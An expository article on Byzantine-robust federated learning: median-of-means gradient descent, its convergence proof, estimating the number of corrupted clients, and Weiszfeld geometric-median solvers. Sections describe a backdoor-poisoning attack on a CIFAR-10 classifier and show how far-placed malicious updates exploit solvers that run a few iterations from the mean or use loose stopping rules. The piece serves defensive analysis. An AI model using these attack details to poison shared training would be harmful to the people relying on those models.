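In Byzantine gradient descent, the method of Chen and colleagues, the server fixes the batches before training starts, and the attackers know them. The method does not rely on luck in how the attackers are spread across batches. Each round has four steps.

1. The server sends the current parameters $\theta$ to all $n$ clients.
2. Each honest client computes the gradient over all of its $N/n$ data samples and returns it. If a client returns nothing, the server fills in an arbitrary vector.
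3. The server averages the gradients within each batch and takes the geometric median $g$ of the $k$ averages.
4. The server moves the parameters to $\theta-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is a fixed step size.

Chen and colleagues count any machine that fails to answer as Byzantine. This rule suits a data centre better than a fleet of phones, because an honest phone that loses its connection uses up some of the tolerance in the table. A server could instead average only the clients in the batch that answered, but the theorem does not cover that.

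For their guarantee, Chen and colleagues assume that the function to minimise, the model's expected error $F(\theta)$ on a fresh sample, is strongly convex. This means that it curves upwards by at least $L>0$ in every direction, so it has a single lowest point $\theta^*$. Its gradient may change by at most $M$ times the distance moved. Linear regression meets these conditions, but neural networks generally do not. The $N$ samples must also be independent draws from one distribution, spread evenly over the clients, although Chen and colleagues note that the amounts per client may differ somewhat if they are of the same order. The server must also know $q$, which they suggest estimating from past failure statistics.

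The theorem requires $2(1+\epsilon)q\le k\le n$ for some fixed $\epsilon>0$, so the batches must outnumber twice the corrupted clients with a margin to spare. With the step size $\eta=L/(2M^2)$, the parameters after $t$ rounds then satisfy, with high probability,

$$\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|\le\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{1-\tfrac{L^2}{4M^2}}\Big)^t\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|+c\,\sqrt{\frac{dk}{N}} ,$$

where $c$ does not depend on $d$, $k$ or $N$. The first term shrinks by a constant factor in every round, and after about $\log N$ rounds only the second is left. More rounds do not reduce that floor.

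Without attackers, the best possible error from $N$ samples is of order $\sqrt{d/N}$. One batch holds $N/k$ samples, so the same formula gives $\sqrt{dk/N}$ for a single batch. Up to constants, the floor in the theorem is therefore the error a server could achieve by training on one clean batch and discarding the other $k-1$, if it knew which batch was clean. For ten corrupted clients, $k$ must exceed 20, so the floor is at least 4.5 times the attack-free error.

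The constant in "about $\log N$ rounds" can be large. For linear regression with standardised inputs, $L=M=1$ and the bound is multiplied by 0.933 each round, so it shrinks tenfold in 33 rounds. That is pessimistic, since a step along the exact gradient would halve the distance each time. If the curvature varies tenfold between directions, so that $M=10L$, the bound takes about 3,700 rounds to shrink tenfold, and all $n$ clients must take part in each.

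A further condition limits the theorem to small models. The number of samples in a batch, $N/k$, must be at least a constant times $d\log(N/k)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The digit-recognition network has 1,663,370 parameters and 60,000 training images, so it misses this by a factor of at least 28 even with a single batch. Chen and colleagues used batching so that several clients could meet the condition together. With $k=n$, each client alone would need more samples than the model has parameters, the same requirement that made one-shot methods unsuitable for phones.

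### How the proof works

Suppose 100 clients are split into 20 batches of five, and up to four clients are corrupted. A batch can be bad because it contains a corrupted client, or because its clients are all honest but hold unrepresentative data. The proof has to show that fewer than half of the batches are bad, counting both kinds.

Call a batch good if the honest average gradient of its clients lies within

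$$r(\theta)=\frac{\xi_1+\xi_2\|\theta-\theta^*\|}{C}$$

of the true gradient $\nabla F(\theta)$ at every $\theta$. Here $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are small numbers that shrink as a batch holds more data, and $C$ is the robustness constant of the geometric median. The radius may grow with the distance from $\theta^*$ because gradients there are larger and noisier. Each batch is good with high probability, and since the batches hold separate data, their failures are independent. A standard bound on coin tosses then makes it very likely that at least 17 of the 20 are good.

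The data never change during training, so these 17 batches stay good throughout. The four corrupted clients can spoil at most four of them in any round, even if the attackers choose different clients each time, so at least 13 of the 20 batches are both good and uncorrupted. Since the averages of these 13 batches lie within $r(\theta)$ of the true gradient, the geometric median of all 20 averages lies within $C\,r(\theta)=\xi_1+\xi_2\|\theta-\theta^*\|$ of it, with $C=4.3$ in this case.

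What remains is ordinary gradient descent with a slightly wrong gradient. Strong convexity and the limit $M$ on how fast the gradient changes imply that one step along the exact gradient multiplies the squared distance to $\theta^*$ by at most $1+\eta^2M^2-\eta L$. This is smallest at $\eta=L/(2M^2)$, where it equals $1-L^2/(4M^2)$. The wrong part of the gradient adds at most $\eta$ times its length, so

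$$\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|\le(1-\rho)\,\|\theta_{t-1}-\theta^*\|+\eta\xi_1,\qquad \rho=1-\sqrt{1-\tfrac{L^2}{4M^2}}-\eta\xi_2 .$$

Each round therefore removes a fixed share $\rho$ of the distance and adds a fixed amount $\eta\xi_1$. The two balance when the distance is $\eta\xi_1/\rho$, which is the floor in the theorem because $\xi_1$ is of order $C\sqrt{dk/N}$.

The constant $C$ matters near the limits of the tolerance table. Chen and colleagues set the permitted share of bad batches halfway between $q/k$ and one half, which gives $C=3+2/\epsilon$. With nine corrupted clients and 20 batches, the most that the table allows, $\epsilon$ is $1/9$ and $C$ is 21. Minsker's sharper lemma would also work in this step of the proof and would lower $C$ to 2.3.

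### Attackers who adapt

A good batch must be accurate at *every* $\theta$, even though training visits only a few points, because nobody chooses those points in advance. It is much easier to prove that a batch average is probably close to the true gradient at any one point fixed beforehand, but this is not enough here. The parameters in round ten depend on what the clients sent in rounds one to nine, and honest clients compute those gradients from the same data every time. The corrupted clients, who know all $N$ samples in this model, can also nudge the parameters towards places where the honest batches happen to be misleading.

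Coin tossing shows how much difference this makes. A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024. Someone who tosses 1,000 fair coins ten times each and then picks one has a 62% chance of finding a coin that landed heads every time. The attackers, like this person, choose after seeing the results.

Chen and colleagues therefore prove uniform convergence, a bound that holds at all parameter values at once. They cover the parameter space with a fine grid, bound the error at each grid point, and use the smoothness of the gradients to extend the bound to the points in between. Because the number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$, the chance that the bound fails at any one of them must be correspondingly tiny, which is why each batch needs more samples than there are parameters. But the proof needs no assumption about how the attackers' behaviour in one round depends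 on earlier rounds.

### Does a larger $k$ really cost accuracy?

If the floor $\sqrt{dk/N}$ is taken literally, the server should use as few batches as $q$ allows, and Chen and colleagues suggest $k=2(1+\epsilon)q$. They also warn that the growth of the error with $k$ "may be an artifact of our proof". Later work supports this, at least for estimating a single mean.

The proof uses the geometric median as a majority vote. Most batch averages lie within some radius of the truth, so the median lies within a constant multiple of that radius. This argument cannot give an error bound much smaller than the radius for a single batch, because it does not use the fact that errors from independent batches point in different directions and partly cancel in the median.

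Minsker and Strawn take the cancellation into account. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of one sample's gradient, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ the total variance over all coordinates and $\|\Sigma\|$ the variance in the noisiest single direction. Minsker's earlier result had the same shape as Chen and colleagues' floor, with the total variance multiplied by a number that grows with the desired confidence. The new bound for the median of means is

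$$C\left(\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{N}}+\sqrt{\|\Sigma\|}\sqrt{\frac kN}\right),$$

where $C$ is now a constant that depends on the type of distribution. The number of batches multiplies only the noisiest direction.

The two terms come from two errors. One is the random fluctuation of the median. A batch average is $\sqrt k$ times as noisy as the average of all the data, but taking the median of $k$ such averages reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt k$, so $k$ cancels. The other is a bias. If the noise is lopsided, the geometric median of the batch averages is centered on a point other than the mean, however many batches there are. Using the balance condition, Minsker and Strawn show that the bias is at most a constant times the standard deviation of a batch average in its noisiest direction, as long as the noise does not concentrate near a single point.

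With $d=10^6$ equally noisy coordinates and $k=20$ batches, the older kind of bound is proportional to $\sqrt{dk}\approx4{,}470$ and the new one to $\sqrt d+\sqrt k\approx1{,}004$. Adding batches barely increases the new bound until $k$ approaches $d$.

This does not repair the training theorem, because Minsker and Strawn assume that no data are corrupted. They also require distributions to have a density, possibly on a lower-dimensional subspace, which excludes gradients with entries that are exactly zero for some samples but not others. Finally, their bound holds with probability $1-e^{-\sqrt k}$, or 98.9% for 20 batches, which is high enough for one estimate but far too low for a grid whose number of points is exponential in $d$.

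The effect of corrupted batches can be worked out for Gaussian noise from the formula for the median's shift in the previous section. If each corrupted client sits in its own batch, the corrupted share of batches is $q/k$ and the noise in a batch average is $\sigma/\sqrt b$. Substituting these for $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ gives a shift of

$$s=\sigma\sqrt{\frac dn}\times\frac{q}{\sqrt{k-2q}} ,$$

where $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$ is the error that the plain mean of $n$ honest updates would have. The shift *falls* as $k$ grows. For 100 clients, 10 of them corrupted, the permitted choices compare as follows:

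| Batches $k$ | Clients per batch $b$ | Chen and colleagues' floor, relative size ($C\sqrt k$) | Shift under Gaussian noise, in multiples of the plain mean's error without attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 55 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 2 | 31 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 35 | 1.1 |

The floor contains an unknown constant, so its column is useful only for comparing rows. The smallest permitted number of batches ranks last in both columns. Even the theorem's bound improves as $k$ rises above $2q$, because $C$ shrinks faster than $\sqrt k$ grows. Under Gaussian noise, batching never helps, because it reduces the honest noise by a factor of $\sqrt b$ but multiplies the corrupted share by $b$, and the second effect is larger.

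A lower bound also supports this. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call Chen and colleagues' rate suboptimal and quote a lower bound that Dong Yin and others proved in 2018. Up to logarithms and the dimension, any algorithm's error is at least of order $\alpha\sqrt{n/N}+1/\sqrt N$. In units of $1/\sqrt N$, that is $q/\sqrt n+1$, compared with $\sqrt q$ for Chen and colleagues. With 10,000 clients and 100 corrupted ones, the lower bound is 2 and Chen and colleagues' rate is 10. The Gaussian shift of the unbatched median depends on $q$ and $n$ in nearly the same way as the lower bound, but has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$.

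Batching is most clearly useful against lopsided noise in a few directions. Suppose each client sends a single number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, which is usually small and occasionally large. The median of many such numbers is 0.69, and adding more clients does not remove this bias. The median of averages of four is 0.92, and of averages of ten 0.97. When the noise is spread evenly over a million coordinates, the same bias is at most of the order of $\sigma$, while the honest updates lie $1{,}000\,\sigma$ from the truth and an attack by a tenth of the clients shifts the median by $112\,\sigma$. For large models with well-spread noise, the server therefore has little reason to give up tolerance to attacks to remove the bias. Batching also saves some computation, because the server has to find the median of $k$ vectors instead of $n$.

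### Misjudging the number of corrupted clients

Choosing $k$ requires an estimate of $q$, which attackers have reason to hide. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when a server designs its rule for $\hat q$ corrupted clients but there are actually $q$.

If $\hat q$ underestimates the number of corrupted clients, the error can be unlimited. For example, the trimmed mean discards the $\hat q$ largest and $\hat q$ smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. If more than $\hat q$ values on one side are extreme, some of them remain in the average. Median of means can fail in the same way. A server that expects four corrupted clients among 100 can use ten batches of ten, but if there are five, each in a different batch, the attackers control half of the batches.

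If $\hat q$ is too high, the error stays bounded but grows. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that for any rule that withstands $\hat q$ corrupted clients there are honest updates for which the squared distance between the output and the honest mean is at least

$$\frac{\hat q}{n-q-\hat q}$$

times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that mean, and that a suitable rule comes within a constant factor of this. Suppose that all 100 clients are honest. A rule that is ready for 4 corrupted clients may have to miss the honest mean by 0.2 times the typical (root-mean-square) honest distance, and one that is ready for 49 by 0.98 times. The second figure is easy to reproduce with the plain geometric median. If 51 honest clients send 0 and 49 send 1, the median is 0 and the mean 0.49, while the typical distance from the mean is 0.5. Independent noise does not split clients into camps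 like this, but differences in their data can, and random batches that mix the camps are one remedy.

Their experiment shows how unequal the two mistakes are. They trained an image classifier with ten classes on CIFAR-10 using the trimmed mean and 16 clients, four of which sent random vectors. When the clients' data were nearly alike, the accuracy was as follows:

| Corrupted clients the server allowed for | Accuracy, none corrupted | Accuracy, four corrupted |
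|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 74.0% |

Underestimating $q$ by one lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points, while overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by less than two. Overestimating does more harm when clients hold very different data. In that setting, with four corrupted clients, allowing for seven instead of four lowered accuracy from 54.6% to 43.7%. The experiment did not include median of means, but the same asymmetry is a reason to use more batches than the best guess of $q$ requires. When $k=n$, the server needs no estimate, because the plain geometric median has no setting that depends on $q$.

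### A test with 20 clients

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, attacked a median of means. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they had the server take the coordinate-wise median of the group averages instead of the geometric median, and draw new random groups for every layer of the network. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 20 clients whose data were alike. The malicious clients trained on poisoned images and then scaled up their updates. Their aim was to plant a backdoor, so that any image with a certain trigger pattern would receive a label they chose. Fenaux and colleagues counted the attack as successful if more than half of the triggered images received that label.

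With one malicious client, the attack failed against the median of means, and only about 6% of triggered images received the chosen label. Against a plain average, the same client succeeded on 88% to 99.6% of triggered images, depending on the trigger. Two malicious clients were enough to defeat the median of means, with success rates of 78% for a trigger blended into the whole image and 99.8% for a small patch. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from about 84% to 83%, so the server would not have noticed the attack. Attacks with four or eight malicious clients were even more successful.

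Whether a limit between one and two is surprising depends on the group size, which Fenaux and colleagues do not state. The table compares the possible layouts by calculation. It assumes equal Gaussian noise $\sigma$ in each coordinate of an honest update, malicious clients who push every coordinate as far as they can, and a median equal to the midpoint of the two middle values when the number of groups is even.

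| Groups | Clients per group | Malicious clients always tolerated | Shift per coordinate, one malicious | Shift per coordinate, two in different groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 or 7 | 1 | $0.22\sigma$ | unlimited |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | $0.19\sigma$ | unlimited |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | $0.15\sigma$ | $0.42\sigma$ |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | $0.10\sigma$ | $0.22\sigma$ |
| 20 | 1 | 9 | $0.07\sigma$ | $0.14\sigma$ |

The results with three or four groups match the tolerance rule. Two malicious clients would land in different groups in 70% of layers with three groups and in 79% with four, and would control the median in those layers. With five or more groups, they never control half of the groups, so the median stays bounded. But the second client doubles or nearly triples the shift, which may be enough for a backdoor.

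Fenaux and colleagues give the second kind of explanation. They argue that each coordinate moves only a little, but every coordinate moves in the harmful direction in every round, and the small pushes add up to a long vector. The steady accuracy fits this account, since an unlimited push would probably have wrecked the model, although attackers who controlled the median could also have held back to stay hidden. If there were in fact five or more groups, the attack succeeded well inside the guaranteed tolerance. The guarantee allows this because it limits how far the aggregate can move but doesn't limit how a small, persistent movement affects the model.

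A second version, in which the server averaged the medians from ten random groupings, did not help. Two malicious clients still reached 76% and 99.8%. Averaging removes the part of the error that varies between groupings, but the attackers push the median in the same direction in all ten. Averaging may even increase the error when there are few groups, because a single grouping in which the attackers hold half of the groups can pull the plain average far off.

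## Computing the geometric median with Weiszfeld iterations

The guarantees so far apply to the exact geometric median, but no formula gives it for more than a few updates, so a server has to approximate it iteratively. The usual method is Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly takes a weighted average of the updates. Its starting point and number of steps affect how much of the guarantee still holds.

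### Minimising a quadratic bound

The server wants the minimum of the total weighted distance $g(z)=\sum_i w_i\|z-u_i\|$, where the weights add up to one. The squared version of this problem is easy, because its solution is a weighted mean. Weiszfeld's method therefore replaces each distance by a quadratic that is never smaller. For any positive number $\eta$,

$$\|z-u_i\|\le\frac12\Big(\frac{\|z-u_i\|^2}{\eta}+\eta\Big),$$

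since the right side minus the left side is $(\|z-u_i\|-\eta)^2/(2\eta)$. The two sides are equal when $\eta$ is the distance itself.

Let $z_t$ be the estimate after $t$ iterations within one training round. Setting $\eta_i=\|z_t-u_i\|$ for every client gives a quadratic function that lies above $g$ everywhere and touches it at $z_t$. Its minimum is the next estimate:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{\sum_i \beta_i u_i}{\sum_i \beta_i},\qquad \beta_i=\frac{w_i}{\|z_t-u_i\|}.$$

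The total distance can't rise from one estimate to the next, because the quadratic is at least as large as $g$ at $z_{t+1}$, and its value there is no larger than its value at $z_t$. Solving the geometric median's balance condition for the median gives the same formula, which is then applied repeatedly. Pillutla and colleagues show that the iteration can also be read as gradient descent on $g$ with a step size of $1/\sum_i\beta_i$, so the step size needs no tuning.

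The geometric median of the honest updates $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ and an attacker's update $(10,10)$ is exactly $(1,1)$. If Weiszfeld's algorithm starts from the mean of these four points, the two coordinates of every iterate are equal by symmetry.

| Iteration | Both coordinates of the estimate | Attacker's share of the weight in that average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 3.00 | 25.0% |
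| 1 | 1.69 | 10.4% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 5.1% |
| 3 | 1.07 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.02 | 3.7% |

The attacker's update stays in the average, and its share settles at 1/28, just enough to cancel the opposite pull of $(0,0)$.

### When an estimate lands on an update

If $z_t$ equals some $u_j$, computing $\beta_j$ requires dividing by zero. As Pillutla and colleagues describe it, the original method then stays at $u_j$, even if $u_j$ is not the median. They credit Harold Kuhn with proving that the estimates converge to the minimum if none of them equals an update.

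Vardi and Zhang's repair first applies their test, which compares the combined pull $\rho_j$ of the other clients at $u_j$ with the number $c_j$ of clients that sent $u_j$. If $\rho_j \le c_j$, then $u_j$ is the median and the server stops. Otherwise the server computes the Weiszfeld average of the other updates and moves the fraction $1-c_j/\rho_j$ of the way there. In the example, an estimate stuck at $(0,0)$ has $\rho_j = 2.41$ and $c_j = 1$, so it moves 59% of the way and reaches $(0.93,0.93)$ in one step.

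Beck and Sabach prevent the collision instead. They start from the medoid and take the same kind of step away from it, which gives a point with a smaller total distance to the updates than any single update has. Since the total never rises afterwards, no later estimate can land on an update. Finding the medoid requires all the pairwise distances. For 100 clients there are 4,950, as many as the server would compute in about 50 Weiszfeld iterations. Pillutla and colleagues add that it is unclear how to do this when the server is allowed to see only averages of updates.

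### The smoothed iteration

Most software uses a simpler repair. It puts a floor $\nu$ under the distances:

$$\beta_i=\frac{w_i}{\max(\nu,\ \|z_t-u_i\|)} .$$

Pillutla and colleagues show that this is exactly Weiszfeld's method for a slightly different function. The distance to $u_i$ has a sharp corner at $u_i$. Within $\nu$ of $u_i$, the new function replaces the distance with the quadratic $\|z-u_i\|^2/(2\nu)+\nu/2$, which meets the distance smoothly at the edge of that region and exceeds it by at most $\nu/2$. If the median is at least $\nu$ away from every update, the smoothing does not move it.

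For a start inside the convex hull of the updates, they prove

$$g(z_t)-g(m)\le\frac{2\|z_0-m\|^2}{\bar\nu\,t}+\frac\nu2 ,$$

where $m$ is the exact median and $\bar\nu$ is the smallest value that any denominator took along the way. It is never below $\nu$. The $\nu/2$ disappears if the median is at least $\nu$ away from every update. To get within $\epsilon$ of the minimum in the worst case, the server sets $\nu$ to about $\epsilon$ and needs a number of iterations of order $1/\epsilon^2$. If the estimates stay well away from the updates, order $1/\epsilon$ is enough.

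This bound is too loose to be informative in the settings that people use. Pillutla and colleagues ran three iterations with $\nu=10^{-6}$. For a start at distance 1 from the median, the bound can then be as large as about 667,000, although the total distance at the start exceeds the minimum by at most 1. The bound is useful only when all updates are far from the estimates. If every update is about 1,000 from the estimates and the start is 100 from the median, the excess after three iterations is at most 6.7.

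Actual convergence is usually much faster. Close to the median, each iteration multiplies the error in a given direction by

$$\frac{\sum_i\beta_i\cos^2\phi_i}{\sum_i\beta_i},$$

where $\phi_i$ is the angle between that direction and the direction from the median to $u_i$. This follows from differentiating the iteration. Along the diagonal in the example, the factor is $10/28\approx0.36$, which matches the last rows of the table. With 100 honest updates at similar distances in nearly perpendicular directions, as independent noise in a large model would produce, it is about 0.01. If ten of the 100 clients are corrupted and sit together at the typical honest distance, it is about 0.12.

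These factors fit the results of Pillutla and colleagues, who reached a good solution in three to five iterations on models from their own training runs. The PyPI page for *geom_median*, Pillutla's solver package, also describes linear convergence (the error shrinks by a constant factor per step) "in almost all practical settings". Pillutla and colleagues then compared different numbers of iterations on handwritten characters. Few iterations gave faster training for the same communication when corruption was low, but more worked better when it was high, so they chose three as a compromise.

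Each iteration computes $n$ distances and one weighted average, which takes on the order of $nd$ operations. With 100 clients and the digit-recognition network of McMahan and colleagues, that is about 830 million additions and multiplications, which an ordinary processor finishes in well under a second. Computation is therefore rarely the limiting factor, but communication can be when the updates stay on the clients, because every iteration then requires another exchange with them.

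### The nearly linear-time algorithm

In 2016 Michael Cohen and four co-authors published a solver that is faster in theory, an interior-point method that finds a point whose total distance is at most $1+\gamma$ times the minimum in time of order $nd\log^3(n/\gamma)$. Its running time depends on the accuracy only through the logarithm, however the points are arranged, while the proven bound for smoothed Weiszfeld grows at least like $1/\epsilon$. Chen and colleagues rely on this algorithm when they state the server's running time for their median of means.

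For sizes that occur in federated learning, such as $n=100$ and $\gamma=1/60{,}000$, the factor $\log^3(n/\gamma)$ is about 3,800 before any constants, whereas Weiszfeld takes 3 to 100 passes over the data. Pillutla and colleagues call the algorithm with this logarithmic factor a landmark but say its practical applicability is unclear.

Cohen and colleagues' algorithm is used outside federated learning. The Python package phenotypic includes it alongside Weiszfeld iterations and uses it by default. According to a comment in the source code, the implementation "applies practical tolerances", so it is not quite the published algorithm. Weiszfeld remains the normal choice in federated learning. For example, *FedReFT* (Siddika, Hossen and colleagues, 2025) uses it when clients fine-tune language models, and each client receives the geometric median of all the *other* clients' parameters.

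### A fixed number of steps from the mean

The mean seems a natural starting point, but it depends on the attacker. Move the attacker in the example from $(10,10)$ to $(a,a)$. The exact median stays at $(1,1)$, but the estimate does not:

| Attacker at $(a,a)$ | Mean | After three iterations | Exact median |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=10$ | 3 | 1.07 | 1 |
| $a=100$ | 25.5 | 1.96 | 1 |
| $a=1{,}000$ | 250.5 | 12.9 | 1 |
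| $a=1{,}000{,}000$ | 250,000.5 | 12,196 | 1 |

For large $a$, three iterations end near $0.012a$.

A short calculation explains the number. Suppose that the corrupted clients, with share $\alpha$, all send one vector at a distance $R$ from the honest updates, and that $R$ is so large that the honest updates look like a single point. Every estimate then lies on the line between the two groups, at a fraction $p$ of the way towards the corrupted one. The honest updates receive a total weight of $(1-\alpha)/(pR)$ and the corrupted ones $\alpha/((1-p)R)$. The new fraction $p'$ therefore satisfies

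$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The mean has $p=\alpha$, so after $t$ iterations

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\Big(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big)^{t+1}.$$

With one client in four corrupted, three iterations give $(1/3)^4=1/81$, and hence $p=1/82\approx0.012$. $R$ cancels, so $p$ does not depend on it. Each step shrinks the attacker's influence by a constant factor, but the remaining influence is always proportional to $R$.

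| Corrupted share $\alpha$ | Fraction of $R$ left in the mean | After 3 iterations | After 10 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00015 | 0.00000000003 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.0000056 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.011 |

For any fixed number of iterations, a single corrupted client can therefore move the result arbitrarily far by sending a long enough vector. The breakdown point is $1/n$, the same as for the plain mean, even though the exact geometric median has a breakdown point of one half. In practice, the attacker needs a much longer vector than against the mean, but can send one just as easily. With a tenth of the clients corrupted, moving the estimate by 1,000 takes an update about 6.6 million away, compared with 10,000 for the mean.

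Published tests may not reveal the weakness. In the harshest attack that Pillutla and colleagues ran, the corrupted clients chose their vectors to reverse the sign of the mean. With a quarter of the weight corrupted, those vectors lie about eight times the parameter vector's length from the honest models. Three iterations starting from the mean would reduce the shift to about a tenth of the parameter vector's length. An attacker targeting the solver would place the corrupted vectors much farther away.

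### Why a stopping rule may not help

The server could instead iterate until the estimate settles. With a quarter of the clients corrupted, it needs one more iteration each time the attacker triples $R$, which is manageable. The outcome depends on how the software tests whether the estimate has settled.

The solver in Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.aggregators*, part of a library for testing attacks on federated learning, starts at the weighted mean, uses a floor of $10^{-6}$ and runs for up to 100 iterations. It stops early when an iteration improves the total distance by no more than a fraction $10^{-10}$ of that total. The attacker's own distance dominates the total, so if the attacker in the example sends $(10^{12},10^{12})$, an improvement of several units counts as negligible. By the formula above, the solver then stops after 22 iterations with both coordinates near 11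 instead of 1. A looser tolerance is worse, and Pillutla and colleagues use $10^{-6}$ with a limit of three iterations, so raising the limit alone would not fix their settings if the solver started at the mean.

PostGIS's *ST_GeometricMedian*, a function for geographic databases, instead runs Weiszfeld's method until the estimate moves by less than a chosen distance between iterations. It runs for up to 10,000 iterations and can raise an error if it has not converged by then. An attacker cannot loosen this tolerance by sending a distant update. In federated learning, a server that can see all the updates could easily use the same rule.

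### Starting at zero

Another option is to start at the zero update, which corresponds to the current model. The attacker has no influence over this point. In the first step, every update longer than $\nu$ contributes a vector of length $w_i$ to the numerator, so an attacker's contribution there is bounded however long its update is.

If we shift the example by $(1,1)$, the honest updates are $(1,1)$, $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, and the median is $(2,2)$. With the attacker at a million in both coordinates, one step from zero gives $(2.00,2.00)$. This accuracy is a coincidence of the symmetric layout, but the attacker's effect is bounded in general. No single step can be longer than $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the largest distance from the current estimate to an honest update (or $\nu$, if that is larger), so a fixed number of steps from a fixed starting point can travel only a limited distance.

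This procedure's formal breakdown point is higher than one half, which is possible because a solver that always starts at zero is not translation-equivariant. Some of the solver's safety comes from staying near the current model.

The iteration converges slowly when an update lies at zero, where the estimate starts. In the original example, the honest client at $(0,0)$ gets a weight of $1/\nu$, or one million when $\nu=10^{-6}$, while the other three clients together have a weight of about 1. After one step, both coordinates of the estimate are about 0.0000017. They then grow by a factor of about 2.4 per iteration, so they are still only 0.00001 after three iterations, and the estimate needs 19 iterations to come within 5% of the median. The factor 2.4 is the combined pull of the other clients divided by the number of clients at zero. Vardi and Zhang's test compares the same two quantities,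 so the estimate moves away from an update only if that update is not the median.

A zero update can come from an attacker, but also from a phone that ran no training steps or a server that fills in zeros for clients that didn't answer. Suppose that 99 of 100 clients send updates of length 1 in nearly perpendicular directions and one client sends zero. The mean has a length of about 0.1. With $\nu=10^{-6}$, three iterations starting from zero give an estimate of length 0.001, so the model moves about 1% as far as it should. Training nearly stops because of one client, even though the effect is bounded, as the theory guarantees.

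A larger floor mostly fixes this. With $\nu=0.1$, three iterations in the original example reach 0.54 instead of 0.00001. But the floor has to suit the scale of the updates. If it is far larger than the distances between updates, every client gets the same weight and the iteration returns the plain mean.

### Choices in published software

Implementations differ on all these settings.

| Implementation | Iterations | Floor $\nu$ | Stops early when the relative improvement is below |
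|---|---|---|---|
| Pillutla and colleagues' experiments | 3 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Blades | up to 100 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
| OpenFL | up to 4 | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| ByzFL | 3 | 0.1 | no such rule |

OpenFL, an open-source framework for federated learning, runs four iterations by default. If a quarter of the clients were corrupted and the solver started at the mean, four iterations would leave the estimate displaced by $1/244$ of the distance to a far attacker. PyPI's *pytorch-optimized geometric median implementation* allows up to 100 iterations and sets the tolerance to $10^{-20}$. Ordinary floating-point numbers can't resolve a relative change that small, so in effect the solver runs until the computed total stops changing or it reaches the iteration limit.

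*ByzFL* (2025) presents a research library for robust federated learning. Its *Geometric Median* documentation page gives $(3.79, 4.79, 5.79)$ as the result for the vectors $(1,2,3)$, $(4,5,6)$ and $(7,8,9)$. The exact median is the middle vector, $(4,5,6)$, which is also the mean, so a solver that started at the mean would have returned it at once. Three smoothed Weiszfeld iterations starting from zero reproduce the printed digits. If all three vectors were shifted so that the middle one was zero, the same solver would return the exact median, so its accuracy depends on where the updates lie relative to the current model.

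Pillutla and colleagues allow any starting point in the convex hull of the updates, which always contains the mean but often not zero. Their convergence bound still covers a start at zero from the second estimate onwards, because every weighted average of the updates lies in the hull. In the group's slides, Pillutla describes a version with a single weighted average, which is one Weiszfeld step from zero and weights each client by the inverse of the length of its update.

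Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation*, also start at the current model, but they iterate until the estimate converges. The devices transmit simultaneously, so their radio signals add up in the air and the server receives each weighted sum directly. When a device's update lies within the floor $\nu$ of the estimate, its weight is so large that its signal would leave the other devices with weak links to the server. Huang and colleagues therefore limit the transmission power and accept some distortion.

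### Additive and relative error

Theorems describe an inexact solver in one of two ways, and the difference matters as soon as an attacker is far away.

An *additive* error of $\epsilon$ means that the total distance at the returned point is at most $g(m)+\epsilon$. The triangle-inequality argument for the exact median goes through with $\epsilon$ added to one side, so the distance $D$ of the returned point from any reference point $z$ satisfies

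$$D\le\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{1-2\alpha}\times(\text{average honest distance from } z)+\frac{\epsilon}{1-2\alpha}.$$

Pillutla and colleagues use a bound of this form. It multiplies the solver's error by two when a quarter of the clients are corrupted and by five when 40% are, but it doesn't depend on the values of the corrupted updates.

A *relative* error of $\gamma$ means that the total is at most $(1+\gamma)\,g(m)$. Here $\epsilon=\gamma\,g(m)$, and $g(m)$ contains the distances to the corrupted updates. Chen and colleagues prove that the extra term is at most

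$$\frac{\gamma}{1-2\alpha}\times(\text{distance from } z \text{ to the farthest update}),$$

and the attacker chooses that distance. The example with three iterations from the mean shows that the danger is real. For every large $a$, the total distance at the estimate is only 2.4% above the minimum, which sounds like a good solution. Yet $\gamma\,g(m)/(1-2\alpha)$ with $\gamma=0.024$ comes to about $0.012R$, and that is how far the estimate actually is from the honest updates. Cohen and colleagues' algorithm comes with a relative guarantee too, so a server that used it would face the same problem.

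Chen and colleagues therefore discard batch averages whose norm exceeds a threshold before they compute the median. They set the threshold to a constant times $d$, high enough that honest batches almost certainly pass, and choose $\gamma=1/N$. The extra term is then of order $d/N$. This is smaller than the unavoidable statistical error of order $\sqrt{d/N}$, because their theorem already requires more samples than parameters.

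The same step would fix a short run that starts from the mean. If the server drops every update more than ten times the typical honest distance away, three iterations with a quarter of the clients corrupted leave a shift of at most about 0.12 of that distance. However, the server has to know the typical distance, a setting the plain geometric median doesn't need.

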